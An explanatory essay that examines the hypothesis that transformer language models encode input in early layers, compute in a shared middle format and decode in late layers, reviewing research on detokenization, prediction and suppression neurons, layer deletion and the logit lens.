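# Encoding, computation and decoding across the layers of a transformer

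## What is claimed when a transformer is said to encode, compute and decode?

A transformer is a neural network that passes a text through a stack of layers, keeping one vector for each piece of the text. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and Llama 3.1 70B has 80. In most models every layer has the same design, so the design doesn't give layer 3 a different job from layer 60, but training may. According to a much-discussed hypothesis, the first layers of a trained model translate the text into an internal format, a long middle stretch of layers computes in that format regardless of the text's original language or notation, and the last layers translate the result back into words.

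Part of the hypothesis's appeal is practical. If the middle layers read and write one common format, an engineer could run some of them twice to add computation, and could look there for results the model has computed before any of them reach the output. But the hypothesis is easy to state so loosely that no measurement could count against it. Any network that turns text into text must do something with the input early and something with the output late, so the question is what the hypothesis claims beyond that.

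### The parts of the stack

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "Libertarian" may become "Libert" and "arian". The model then looks up a vector for each token in the embedding, a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. The residual stream is a vector that the model keeps at each token position. It starts as the token's embedding vector, and every layer adds its output to it. A hidden state is the value of the stream at one position after a given layer.

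Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions (in a model that predicts the next token, only from earlier ones and the position itself). The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, then works on each position separately. Write h(l) for the hidden state after l layers, so that h(0) is the embedding. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the update as follows:

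a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before a component reads it. With f standing for both additions together, the update shortens to h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)), as long as one remembers that the attention part of f also draws on the hidden states at earlier positions. After the last layer L, the unembedding, a matrix W with one row per vocabulary token, turns the final hidden state into one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

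p = softmax(W · Norm(h(L)))

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the final hidden state equals the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers contributed. Neighbouring hidden states therefore tend to resemble each other, and resemblance on its own is weak evidence that two layers belong to one stage. A middle hidden state also has the same number of coordinates as the final one, so the logit lens can apply the last normalisation and the unembedding to it and show which tokens come out. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) points out that this amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing.

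Entropy and KL divergence summarise such a reading. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and is zero when one token has all of it. KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how much a distribution q differs from a reference distribution p, usually the model's final prediction, and is zero only when the two are identical.

Because hidden states have the same width at every layer, their "format" can differ only in which directions in the vector carry which information. Two layers share a format if a component that picks out the subject of a sentence from one layer's hidden states could also pick it out from the other's. The format must change somewhere between the first layer and the last, because the hidden state at "Libert" starts as a description of "Libert" and ends as a prediction of the next token, "arian". Later positions also draw on this hidden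 state through attention at every layer.

### Older versions of the idea

An earlier version of the hypothesis was about grammar. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied the depth at which linguistic information becomes available in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in masked words using the context on both sides. They froze the 24-layer version and trained small classifiers, called probes, on its hidden states for eight labelling tasks. On average, five of the tasks followed the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline: parts of speech, constituents, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

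The paper's detailed results have held up better than its headline claim. Tenney and colleagues located each task in two ways. In one, they trained a probe on a weighted mix of all the layers and used the learned weights to see which layers it relied on. In the other, they gave the probe one more layer at a time and recorded how much each addition raised its score. The weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20, but for many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7. They attributed the difference to easy examples, which can be resolved in early layers using shallow cues. So two reasonable measures, applied to the same model and tasks, already pointed to different depths in 2019.

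The order also held only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes of the early layers labelled Toronto a place. They relabelled it an organisation, meaning the sports team, only after the probe for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the thing getting smoked. Tenney and colleagues also cautioned that finding a pattern in the hidden states does not show how the network uses it, which applies to every probing result since.

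BERT does not write text from left to right, so this work could not show how a model turns an idea back into tokens. Evidence on this came in 2022, when interpretability researchers trained transformers of up to 64 layers with an altered activation function, intended to make single neurons easier to understand, and then looked at the snippets of text on which individual neurons fired. Many early neurons responded to words that the tokeniser had split, for instance to "ing" where it completed "Trending". Others responded to "die" in only one language, with separate neurons for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In the middle layers, the researchers found a neuron that responded to numbers, but only those that count people. Near the output, they found neurons that helped turn words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", as part of producing "stragglers". The researchers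 called the early processing de-tokenization and the late processing re-tokenization.

These were selected examples, and the researchers called the layout very preliminary. They also grew more pessimistic about judging a neuron by the texts that activate it most strongly, because its weaker activations may mean something else. An abstract neuron in the middle layers also doesn't establish that the model uses a format shared across languages, since a neuron for numbers of people might respond only to English.

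### Four claims that can fail separately

The current version of the hypothesis adds the missing common format in the middle. MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data*, a news account of research by Wu and collaborators, extends the hypothesis beyond language to images and audio. Initial layers process data in its own language or modality, and later layers process all of it in a form that no longer depends on the modality. Ng, a blogger who experiments with running blocks of layers twice, gives the plainest wording in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026): "early layers encode, middle layers reason, late layers decode".

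Here "encoding" means the work of the early layers and "decoding" the work of the late ones, but both words also have other uses. The original transformer, built for translation, had two separate stacks: an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the target. The hypothesis is about a single stack. Most of the models in question have an architecture called "decoder-only", but their early layers still encode in the sense used here. Engineers also use "decoding" for the way a model generates text, which involves choosing one token from the output probabilities, appending it and running the whole stack again. That happens between passes through the stack, whereas the stages in the hypothesis occur within one pass.

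Taken apart, the hypothesis makes four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The claim is that early processing depends on the form of the input and that this dependence then fades. The dependence is true by definition at h(0), because the embedding represents only the token. In the next layers, components should treat Chinese differently from English, or from Base64 (a code that writes data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols). Such components would be transducers, meaning that they convert information from one format to another without solving the task. The claim would be wrong if the hidden states continued to depend on the input's form through the last layer.

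The boldest of the four claims is that the middle layers compute in a format shared across forms and tasks. Some researchers expect this format to be neutral and others expect it to be closer to the model's dominant language, but either would count as shared. Sharing across languages does not guarantee sharing across tasks, since arithmetic and literary paraphrase could use different directions of the residual stream even if neither depended on the language of the prompt. A model could also assemble tokens into words in its early layers and split words into tokens in its late layers, with separate English and Chinese machinery in between. The claim about the middle layers would then be false even though the claims about the early and late layers were true.

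The claim about decoding is that the work of the late layers depends on the form of the output. A little of this is true automatically, because the final hidden state has to line up with the unembedding. A translation prompt can distinguish this claim from the one about early layers. If the input is French and the output is English, the late hidden states should group by the English output. The claim would be false for a model whose last layers are still solving the problem.

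The last claim is that the changes between stages are narrow. A phase boundary is a depth at which some measured property changes over few layers compared with the length of the stages on either side. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, Ng puts encoding at layers 0 to 5, reasoning at roughly 10 to 50 and decoding at roughly 55 to 64. The gap between encoding and reasoning is short compared with the reasoning stage but about as long as the encoding stage, so by his figures the early change is hardly narrow. If the changes are not narrow, the other three claims could still be true, but they would describe a gradient, and "stage" would be a convenient word for part of it. A property can also change abruptly at some depth without any change of format.

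Four kinds of measurement are relevant to these claims. A lens turns a hidden state from a middle layer into token probabilities. A similarity matrix compares every pair of layers by how closely the similarities among a set of inputs in one layer match those in the other. The score is usually centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ranges from 0 to 1. A cross-language comparison runs the same content through the model in several languages or notations. Deletion, a form of ablation, removes a layer and measures how the output changes.

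| Claim | Lens | Similarity matrix | Cross-language comparison | Deleting a layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early work depends on input form | Early readings lie far from the final prediction | Early layers differ from the middle layers | The same content starts apart in two languages and converges | Deleting an early layer does severe damage, because later layers receive unconverted input |
| The middle uses a shared format | Readings make little progress towards the next token, or show related concepts whatever the input language | The middle layers form one large block of high similarity | Same content in two languages lies closer than different content in one language | Deleting one middle layer does little damage, because its neighbours read and write the same format |
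| Late work depends on output form | KL divergence from the final prediction falls mainly here, and readings turn into tokens of the output language | Late layers form a block of their own, unlike the middle | Hidden states separate again, by output language | Deleting a late layer harms the token now due more than the tokens after it |
| Changes are narrow | The curves for entropy or KL divergence bend within a few layers | Blocks have sharp edges, where a gradient would give a band fading away from the diagonal | Curves for content and language cross within a few layers | Damage jumps between neighbouring layers |

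Some columns distinguish between explanations better than others. Severe damage from deleting the first layer fits the encoding claim, but *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) gives a simpler explanation. The first layer acts as an extension of the embedding, and without it later layers receive input unlike anything in training. Blocks of similarity arise partly because each layer adds its output to its input, as noted above. If deleting a middle layer does little damage, the middle layers may share a format, or each may just do very little. Only the cross-language comparison tests for a shared format directly, and even then later layers can use two hidden states differently when they are close together.

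### The rival accounts

On the iterative refinement view, there are no separate stages, and every layer improves a running guess at the output. The idea comes from work on residual networks for images. Belrose, Furman and colleagues adopted it for language models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), where each layer performs "an incremental update to a latent prediction of the next token". A more formal version holds that each update f(h) moves the hidden state h in a direction that lowers the loss, the model's error on the next token. This means that f(h) has on average a negative dot product with the gradient of the loss at h. This version conflicts with the stage hypothesis less than it seems to, because the gradient depends on everything the later layers will do. A layer that merely converts Chinese into an internal format could therefore satisfy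 the condition. The two views disagree about whether the early and middle updates improve a guess at the output that a suitable lens could read. A long stretch of layers with no such improvement would count against refinement, and steady improvement from the first layer onward would count against a separate middle stage.

Lad and colleagues accept that there are stages but count four, which they proposed after deleting and swapping layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. In detokenization, early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names. In feature engineering, the model builds up information about the entities and the context while getting hardly any closer to predicting the next token. Prediction ensembling starts about halfway through the model, where many components, including "prediction neurons" that each raise the probability of certain tokens, jointly turn features into candidates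 for the next token. In the last stage, residual sharpening, the model suppresses what has become noise. They rename this stage residual calibration in the published abstract of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. The new name better fits their observation that in some Pythia models the entropy of the lens reading rises in the final layers, since sharpening would lower it.

These four stages correspond only loosely to encode, compute and decode, even if the last two stages are merged. Lad and colleagues define their stages by what each contributes to predicting a token, and the definitions don't require English and Chinese to share anything. The depths also differ. Prediction ensembling begins at a relative depth (a layer's number divided by the number of layers) of about 0.5, while Ng's decoding begins at about 0.86. Different models and measures may account for some of that gap.

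Csordás and colleagues argue that the layers divide into two groups near the middle of the stack. Layers in the first half integrate information across the text and may build on one another's results. Layers in the second half refine the probability distribution for the next token and compute little that later tokens can use. This account resembles the stage hypothesis in having a boundary, and iterative refinement in its description of the layers after that boundary. However, it has no separate encoding stage, and its boundary separates useful computation from minor refinement without implying a change of format. Part of their evidence is that layers past the midpoint of Llama 3.1 70B change the residual stream much less, relative to its size, than earlier layers do. Some decline would appear in any deep stack, because the stream grows as layers add to it and an update of fixed size becomes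 a smaller fraction of the total. But that growth would produce a gradual decline, whereas they report a sharp drop, with contributions rising again in the last few layers.

A 2026 review by Curth and colleagues also cites two other proposals. Queipo-de Llano and colleagues divide the stack into mixing, compression and refinement. Gupta and colleagues propose that early layers predict statistically likely tokens and later layers use context to correct those predictions. On this last proposal, the early layers already produce something like an output, whereas the encoding claim says only that they convert the input.

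Stages might also differ from token to token. Lad and colleagues caution that their stages describe aggregate patterns, that particular kinds of token probably follow their own course, and that more than one stage can be under way at once. The Toronto example is an early case of such variation. Depth might vary because some tokens need more computation than others. Once a model has the "st" and "rag" of "stragglers", it has very little left to compute, while the first token of an answer to a hard question may need most of the layers.

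This possibility makes the claim of narrow changes hard to test, because nearly all published curves are averages over many tokens. Suppose every token in a 40-layer model switches from the middle stage to decoding within a single layer, but the switch is equally likely to fall anywhere between layers 15 and 35. The average curve would then be a smooth ramp twenty layers long, just as it would if every token changed gradually. Distinguishing the two cases requires measurements on single tokens.

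## What do the first and last layers do that the middle layers do not?

If the early layers convert the input and the late layers produce the output, each end of the stack should contain kinds of attention heads and MLP neurons that the middle lacks. The heads in an attention layer run in parallel, each with its own learned rule for which earlier positions to draw on. An MLP layer often has several thousand neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. Interpretability researchers have described heads and neurons at both ends in some detail. The early ones mostly deal with words that the tokeniser has split.

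### From fragments to a word

When a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", later layers can do little with the word until some position represents all of it. Combining the fragments into one representation is called detokenization. It normally happens at the last fragment's position, because a position cannot attend to later ones.

The June 2025 version of Lad and colleagues' paper covers 16 models from five families. In it, they place the start of this joining immediately after the first layer. They treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding, with an output that depends only on the current token.

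The description needs a correction for GPT-2. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses only the model's weights to work out what its first attention layer favours. Apart from a rescaling, the input to that layer at position i is a token vector e(i) plus a position vector p(i). A head's attention score between positions i and j multiplies the two inputs through a matrix M, so it expands into separate terms. One term, e(i) · M · e(j), measures how well the two tokens go together regardless of their positions. Another, p(i) · M · p(j), depends only on the positions.

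The token term favoured fragments that belong together. For "tarian", the highest-scoring earlier token in head 4 was "Liber". For "Jackson", head 7 favoured "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Kamoda and colleagues scored each head by how reliably it ranks tokens that join up with the current one above tokens that don't. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 reached 0.88, but several heads were at or below chance. The position terms favour nearby tokens, whatever they are. GPT-2's first layer is therefore set up to attend to nearby tokens, although we can't tell from the weights how much this helps the later layers.

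Lad and colleagues found that, across their models, attention to nearby tokens is strongest in the early layers and weakens with depth. Some early heads are "subjoiner" heads, which link the fragments of one word. To find these heads, they compared 16-token inputs whose last four tokens form a word, such as "circumnavigate" or "refurbishments", with inputs whose last four tokens don't. In head 5 of layer 2 in Pythia 2.8B, the last fragment of a word attended most strongly to the word's first fragment, but the comparison inputs showed no such pattern.

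An attention pattern shows which positions a head reads from, but not whether later components use what it copies. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested this by swapping activations between runs of Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They split words that the tokeniser keeps whole, for example "poor" into "po" and "or", so that the intact word could serve as a reference. Their score, canonicity, is the cosine similarity at layer 30 between the hidden states of the last fragment and the intact word.

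Some splits work better than others. "Po" and "or" score 0.91, while "err" and "or" score 0.48. The model also makes worse predictions about what comes next when a split scores low. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts sensible continuations such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the predictions include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word.

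Busigin and Pinter used these differences to separate the effect of attention from that of the MLP. "Poor" and "error" share their last fragment in the splits above, so an MLP at that position receives the same local input in both, and any difference must come from attention. Across 6,409 such pairs, they copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. Copying the attention output of the second layer (layer 1, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap, and copying anything earlier had no effect. In ordinary phrases that share a last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same copying closed only about 6% of the gap, so most of the effect is specific to joining fragments.

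Splits that share their first fragment gave the opposite result. For example, "fo" and "lder" work well, but "fo" and "od" work badly. The attention output was nearly the same in both runs, and copying it closed 1% of the gap, while copying the second layer's MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings in a signal about the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the fragment already there. In longer words, the fragments in between pass the signal along. Two-fragment words were 80% of the way there by layer 2, and six-fragment words by layer 6.

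The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but its depth varied with how the model represents token order. Models with rotary position embeddings, which give attention direct access to the distance between two tokens, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. Busigin and Pinter suggest that these models must first compute which token is adjacent, but they haven't tested this.

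Some of the early MLP neurons involved are n-gram neurons, which fire at the end of particular token sequences. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) lists examples from earlier research that fire on the last tokens of split words, famous names and commands in the typesetting language LaTeX. Some neurons in Pythia models fire on several unrelated sequences, including "apple developer" and "research.gate", so one such neuron can't identify a word by itself, though a combination of them might.

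### What the finished word contains

Detokenization matters most for words that have no token of their own, which artificial splits leave out. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied these words too in *From Tokens to Words*, mainly in Llama-2-7B. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping each in a typical position so that "ing" still came last. A classifier then labelled the hidden state at each last token as word or nonword, based on its four nearest neighbours in the training set. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, climbed between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13.

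To check whether the classifier was only detecting familiar token sequences, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last fragment, where accuracy was 61%. This control is imperfect because the model has seen one fewer transition between fragments at that position. That leaves less evidence for identifying a nonword, so accuracy should fall even if the classifier relies only on familiarity.

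Kaplan and colleagues tested this more directly by taking the hidden state at a word's last fragment and inserting it as a single input into a new prompt to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced all the tokens of the original word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input. For about 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The successes also qualify the idea that the early layers translate into a new format, since the first layer can evidently still use much of the information in a vector from layer 7.

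Feucht and colleagues studied the same process by tracking which information about tokens disappears from the hidden states. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to predict the current token, the next one or one of the three before it from a single hidden state. At most positions, the probes kept working for many layers. But on the last token of names such as "Star Wars", and of words split into several tokens in Wikipedia text, their accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply within the early layers. The first and middle tokens of names showed no comparable drop.

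This is the best evidence so far that dependence on the input's surface form fades, but it holds only at the positions where words and names end. "Erasure" is also too strong a term, because Kaplan and colleagues recovered the full sequence of fragments from the last position in the same model at similar depths. The information therefore survives in some form that a linear probe misses. The effect is also unreliable for detecting individual words. When Feucht and colleagues used it to extract Llama-2-7B's implicit vocabulary from 500 Wikipedia articles, about 45% of the roughly 1,800 sequences they recovered were split words or names, but these covered under 2% of the split words in the text. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names.

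How deep detokenization goes depends heavily on what one measures, even within one model:

| Measurement on Llama-2-7B | Layers | Approximate relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped hidden state recovers 80% of the gap, two to six fragments (Busigin and Pinter) | 2 to 6 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Model can repeat the word from one vector (Kaplan and colleagues) | best at 5 to 7 | 0.2 |
| Classifier separates words from nonwords (Kaplan and colleagues) | best at 13 | 0.4 |
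| Vector at the last fragment lies closest to the intact word's own embedding (Kaplan and colleagues) | best at 15 | 0.5 |

These numbers needn't conflict. Swapping hidden states measures the depth at which the last position holds enough information for later layers to complete the computation, while the comparison with the embedding measures the depth at which the result most resembles the intact word. But one could justify placing the end of the encoding stage either a tenth of the way through the stack or halfway through it.

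Kaplan and colleagues see the MLPs' role differently. They think attention gathers a word's fragments and the MLPs then retrieve the word from an inner lexicon. As evidence, they report that removing the MLP outputs that point to the full word, which affected only about 5% of layers for any one word, cut the rate at which the full word appeared at the last fragment from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect.

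Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the model retrieves discrete entries. They multiplied the second layer's MLP output by factors from 0 to 4, and canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at the normal strength, then declined, with no threshold. But I'd expect a lookup to produce much the same result, because the scaling happens after the MLP has produced its vector, and half of a stored vector would have a weaker effect than all of it. Kaplan and colleagues also call their lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors combine to form a word and more than one layer may hold it, so the two groups disagree less than it first appears.

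The early layers do more than convert the input from one form to another. Joining "po" to "or" might count as conversion, but the meaning of "patrolling" doesn't follow from "pat" and "rolling", so the model has to supply it from what it learned in training. For names, it also supplies facts. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier findings that information about an entity collects at its last token in the early layers. "Space" could be followed by "Jam" or "Station", so the model can add that the Space Needle is in Seattle only at the end of the name. If the prompt asks which city the Space Needle is in, adding that fact is a large part of the task.

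Kaplan and colleagues measured the consequence by asking Llama-2-7B for the capitals of countries. It answered correctly 88% of the time when the country's name was split in two, against 95% when the name was intact. Removing random MLP outputs lowered accuracy on the split names to 74%, while removing the outputs that point to the country's name lowered it to 41%. The extra 33-point drop shows that the answer depends on the assembled word, but not whether the model retrieves the capital at the depth where it assembles the word or later.

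The model also keeps developing a word's meaning after it has assembled the word. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different senses in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle of the stack and then declined. The curve doesn't show where the model stops assembling words and starts interpreting them.

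### Raising and lowering single tokens

At the output end, the best-described parts are neurons that act directly on the vocabulary. Suppose a neuron adds the vector w to the residual stream when it fires. Multiplying w by the unembedding W gives one number x per vocabulary token, the neuron's direct effect on that token's score. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of these numbers, Lad and colleagues classify neurons by two quantities:

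skew = average of ((x − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴

Kurtosis is high when a neuron affects a few tokens far more than the rest, and skew gives the direction of those large effects. A prediction neuron has high kurtosis and positive skew, so it strongly raises a small set of tokens. For instance, it might raise a few dozen words ending in "-ing" and barely affect the other 50,000 tokens. A suppression neuron has high kurtosis and negative skew, so it pushes a small set of tokens down.

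In all 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear at about half depth. Their density peaks at a relative depth of roughly 0.85 and falls in the last tenth of the stack, where suppression neurons outnumber them. The numbers of both types vary widely between models. In Microsoft's best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, which is five to eight times the density in GPT-2. The norm of the MLP outputs also peaks in the final layers of every model, where these neurons are concentrated.

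The definition of a prediction neuron favors late layers because it multiplies a neuron's output by the unembedding as if no layers came in between. A neuron at a relative depth of 0.3 could determine the next token through its effect on later layers and still not count. The late position of prediction neurons therefore shows that direct effects on single tokens are concentrated in late layers, but earlier layers may still influence which token comes next.

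Lad and colleagues also tested how these neurons work together. They selected 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL with large effects on tokens ending in "-ing". Given 24 tokens of context, they trained linear probes to tell whether the final token ends in "-ing", which it did in half the cases. The probes used the neurons' activations one position earlier, where the model predicts that token. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own predictions. Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model.

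This fits their picture of an ensemble, in which many weak contributions add up to a prediction. The comparison with the model is a little unfair, though, because the probe is trained on one yes-or-no question, while the model must choose among all tokens. Tenney and colleagues' caution about probes also applies here.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) examined the MLP in the last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and identified readable roles for 27 of its 3,072 neurons. Five of them fire almost always together and push the output towards common words such as "the" and "and". Ten suppress wrong candidates or help to complete split words. Five respond to boundaries such as the end of a paragraph, and the remaining seven fire on most ordinary text.

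The group of neurons with the larger output mattered less to prediction. On tokens that are hard for the model to place, the five neurons favouring common words supply 54% of the MLP's output by norm, but removing them raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by only 0.2%. Removing the ten suppressing neurons, which supply 23% of the output, raised it by 1.3%. Like the "-ing" probes, this suggests that much of what the late layers do is rule tokens out.

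The seven neurons that fire on ordinary text predict whether the MLP helps. When none of them fire, the MLP raises the probability of the correct next token by 0.19 on average. When five or more fire, which happens in nearly nine tenths of the sample by Balogh's counts, it lowers that probability slightly. But even when all seven fire, the MLP moves the correct token into first place more often than out of it. It makes the model less confident and somewhat more accurate, so "calibration" describes this layer better than "sharpening".

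Balogh's results also bear on whether the last layer still solves problems, which would count against the decoding claim. Across 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up the contributions of the other 3,000 or so neurons and checked whether they alone would put the right answer among the ten most likely tokens. They did for 18 prompts, most of them tightly constrained, such as completing the speed of light with "second" after "300,000 km per". "Paris" as the capital of France ranked 6,092nd. So on most prompts, the last MLP adjusts an answer that is already there.

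I put less weight on Balogh's claim that such readable structure exists only in the last layer. Balogh measured how often pairs of neurons fire on the same tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. The known group in the last layer reached 0.998, while an automatic search of the earlier layers never found more than 0.38. But the same search found only 0.12 in the last layer, so it missed the known group, and its failure to find similar groups in earlier layers is weak evidence that none exist. The roles of the 27 neurons are also mostly descriptive. Switching off the neuron that best indicates the hard cases changed perplexity by less than 0.1%.

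### Where the model stops needing attention

Only attention moves information between positions, so its importance at a given depth indicates whether the model is still gathering context there. Kaplan and colleagues measured attention across the layers of Llama-2-7B for 5,571 two-token words. Attention from the second token to the first was high in the first two or three layers, then fell by up to 90%. Attention from single-token words to the preceding token started lower but was higher in the later layers, so the early peak is specific to detokenization.

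A layer that gives little attention weight to one neighbour may still need attention. In *SHISHULM*, Kumar and Srinivasan (2025) tested whether the top layers need it by training altered models from scratch. They took designs with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, removed attention from the top third of the layers and added a few MLPs to restore the parameter count. After training on 50 billion tokens, the largest altered model had a perplexity of 10.54, against 10.67 for the ordinary design. At 350 million parameters, the altered model was slightly worse, at 12.60 against 12.49. In the two smallest sizes, where they tried other proportions, results got clearly worse once fewer than about half of the attention layers remained.

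A model can therefore do the last third or so of its processing separately at each position, without taking in more information from the context. We would expect this if the late layers turn a finished result into a token, and it agrees with Csordás and colleagues' account of the second half of the layers.

But a model trained without late attention can learn to gather its context earlier, so the experiment shows only that models can do without late attention. Ordinary models may still use it. Kumar and Srinivasan cite a proposal by Queipo-de Llano and colleagues that the last 15% of layers refine the output through attention to nearby tokens. The experiment's benchmarks were also mostly short common-sense questions. A task that requires the model to look something up in a long document in its last layers might give a different result.

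Kumar and Srinivasan then made neighbouring attention-free layers share weights in pairs. This removed about 250 million parameters from the largest model and raised its perplexity only from 10.54 to 10.75. I'd expect a larger increase if each late layer had a specialised job. The late layers seem to specialise as a group more than individually, except perhaps the last one.

### What this leaves open about the middle

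Early heads that join word fragments and late neurons that make single tokens more or less likely are good evidence that the first and last layers do different work. They fit the idea of a transducer at each end, though the early one also retrieves meaning. They don't establish that the middle layers perform a shared computation.

The middle region is also smaller than usually described. In the swapping experiments, detokenization takes up the first 6 to 30% of the layers, depending on the model. Prediction neurons start at about half depth. That leaves perhaps a fifth to two fifths of the layers with neither, whereas Ng's reasoning stage covers more than half. One could count the first prediction neurons as part of the middle stage, but then their presence would no longer mark where decoding begins.

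Researchers find these specialised parts by their relation to tokens. A subjoiner head connects input tokens, and a prediction neuron acts on output tokens. A neuron that helps to add two numbers, or to keep track of who is speaking in a story, can't be identified this way. The middle layers look unspecialised in these surveys partly because the method can't detect specialised parts there. They could hold one computation that serves every task, or hundreds of separate ones.

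The experiments on words do not compare languages either. Nearly all of them use English. The exception is a practical application in which Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B new single tokens for Arabic words that it normally receives as several tokens. They built each new token's vector from the hidden state the model had already formed for the word, then briefly trained the new vectors while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Accuracy on Arabic text was 53.2%, compared with 53.5% with the original tokens. So the model assembles Arabic words into usable units much as it does English ones. The test did not measure whether the Arabic word for "house" ends up in the same format as the English word.

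## When can the next token be read from the hidden state?

Specialised heads and neurons show where the network handles words, but not how close the model is to its prediction at a given depth. The most direct way to find out is to take the hidden state after layer l and treat it as the final one:

reading(l) = softmax(W · Norm(h(l)))

This is the logit lens. It needs no training because W and Norm are the model's own unembedding and final normalisation. At the last layer, the reading is the model's actual output, so the KL divergence between the reading and the final prediction must reach zero there in every model. Only the layers where the divergence falls and the shape of the fall are evidence. A long run of layers with no fall would favour a separate middle stage, while a steady fall would favour iterative refinement.

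### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The post applied it to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so before the first layer the lens returns the input token. It was therefore reasonable to expect, as nostalgebraist did, that the early layers would look mostly like the input and the late layers mostly like the output, with a gradual change in between.

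The input token dropped out of the top readings after one layer. From then on, the readings moved smoothly towards the final prediction and often came close to it long before the last layer. Some very early readings were nonsense, but others were sensible mistakes. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early reading was "oreceptor", later replaced by the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the readings went from "million" to a comma and never reached "billion". GPT-2 seemed to work by iterative refinement, turning its input into a rough prediction almost at once and improving it over the remaining layers.

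Commenters then pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance, because its value depends on which of the two distributions is the reference, and one can't add up steps along a path. Suppose P gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while Q gives them 0.9999 and 0.0001. The divergence is 3.9 (using natural logarithms) with P as the reference, but only 0.7 with Q as the reference. The reading before the first layer resembles Q, since nearly all its probability is on the input token. With the final prediction as the reference, its divergence was bound to be large, and any layer that spread the probability out would seem to have moved most of the way to the output.

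In an addendum, nostalgebraist used the input as the reference and still found a jump at the first layer, but a much smaller one. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000 tokens, so the first layer lowers its rank without erasing it.

One of the examples doesn't fit steady refinement. The text gave one meaning of "plasma", then repeated its opening phrase, "when people say", so the model had to predict "plasma" as the next word. It did, but "plasma" ranked low in the readings until the last few layers. Later layers preserved the word unusually well at the position where it first occurred. The answer was therefore already available to the model at that earlier position, but a lens on the final position couldn't show it until attention had copied it there.

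### How a rotation can hide an answer

The logit lens works only if the middle layers use the same directions for tokens as the last layer. *interpreting GPT* noted that a model could make the same predictions as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at every layer. The rotations would lose no information, but the logit lens readings would make no sense.

A model with a two-dimensional hidden state and three tokens shows the effect. Its unembedding has rows (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, 0) for C, and it has no normalisation. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the hidden state.

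| Hidden state | Scores for A, B, C | Probabilities for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0, 2, 0 | 0.11, 0.79, 0.11 |
| (2, 0), the same state rotated by 90° | 2, 0, −2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |

In the first state, B is clearly the most probable token. In the rotated state, the lens gives A an even higher probability, although the content is the same. The map that sends (x, y) to (−y, x) turns the rotated state back into the first, where B has a probability of 0.79. If a late layer performed that rotation, the logit lens would show B jumping from 0.12 to 0.79 there, and the layer would appear to have computed the answer.

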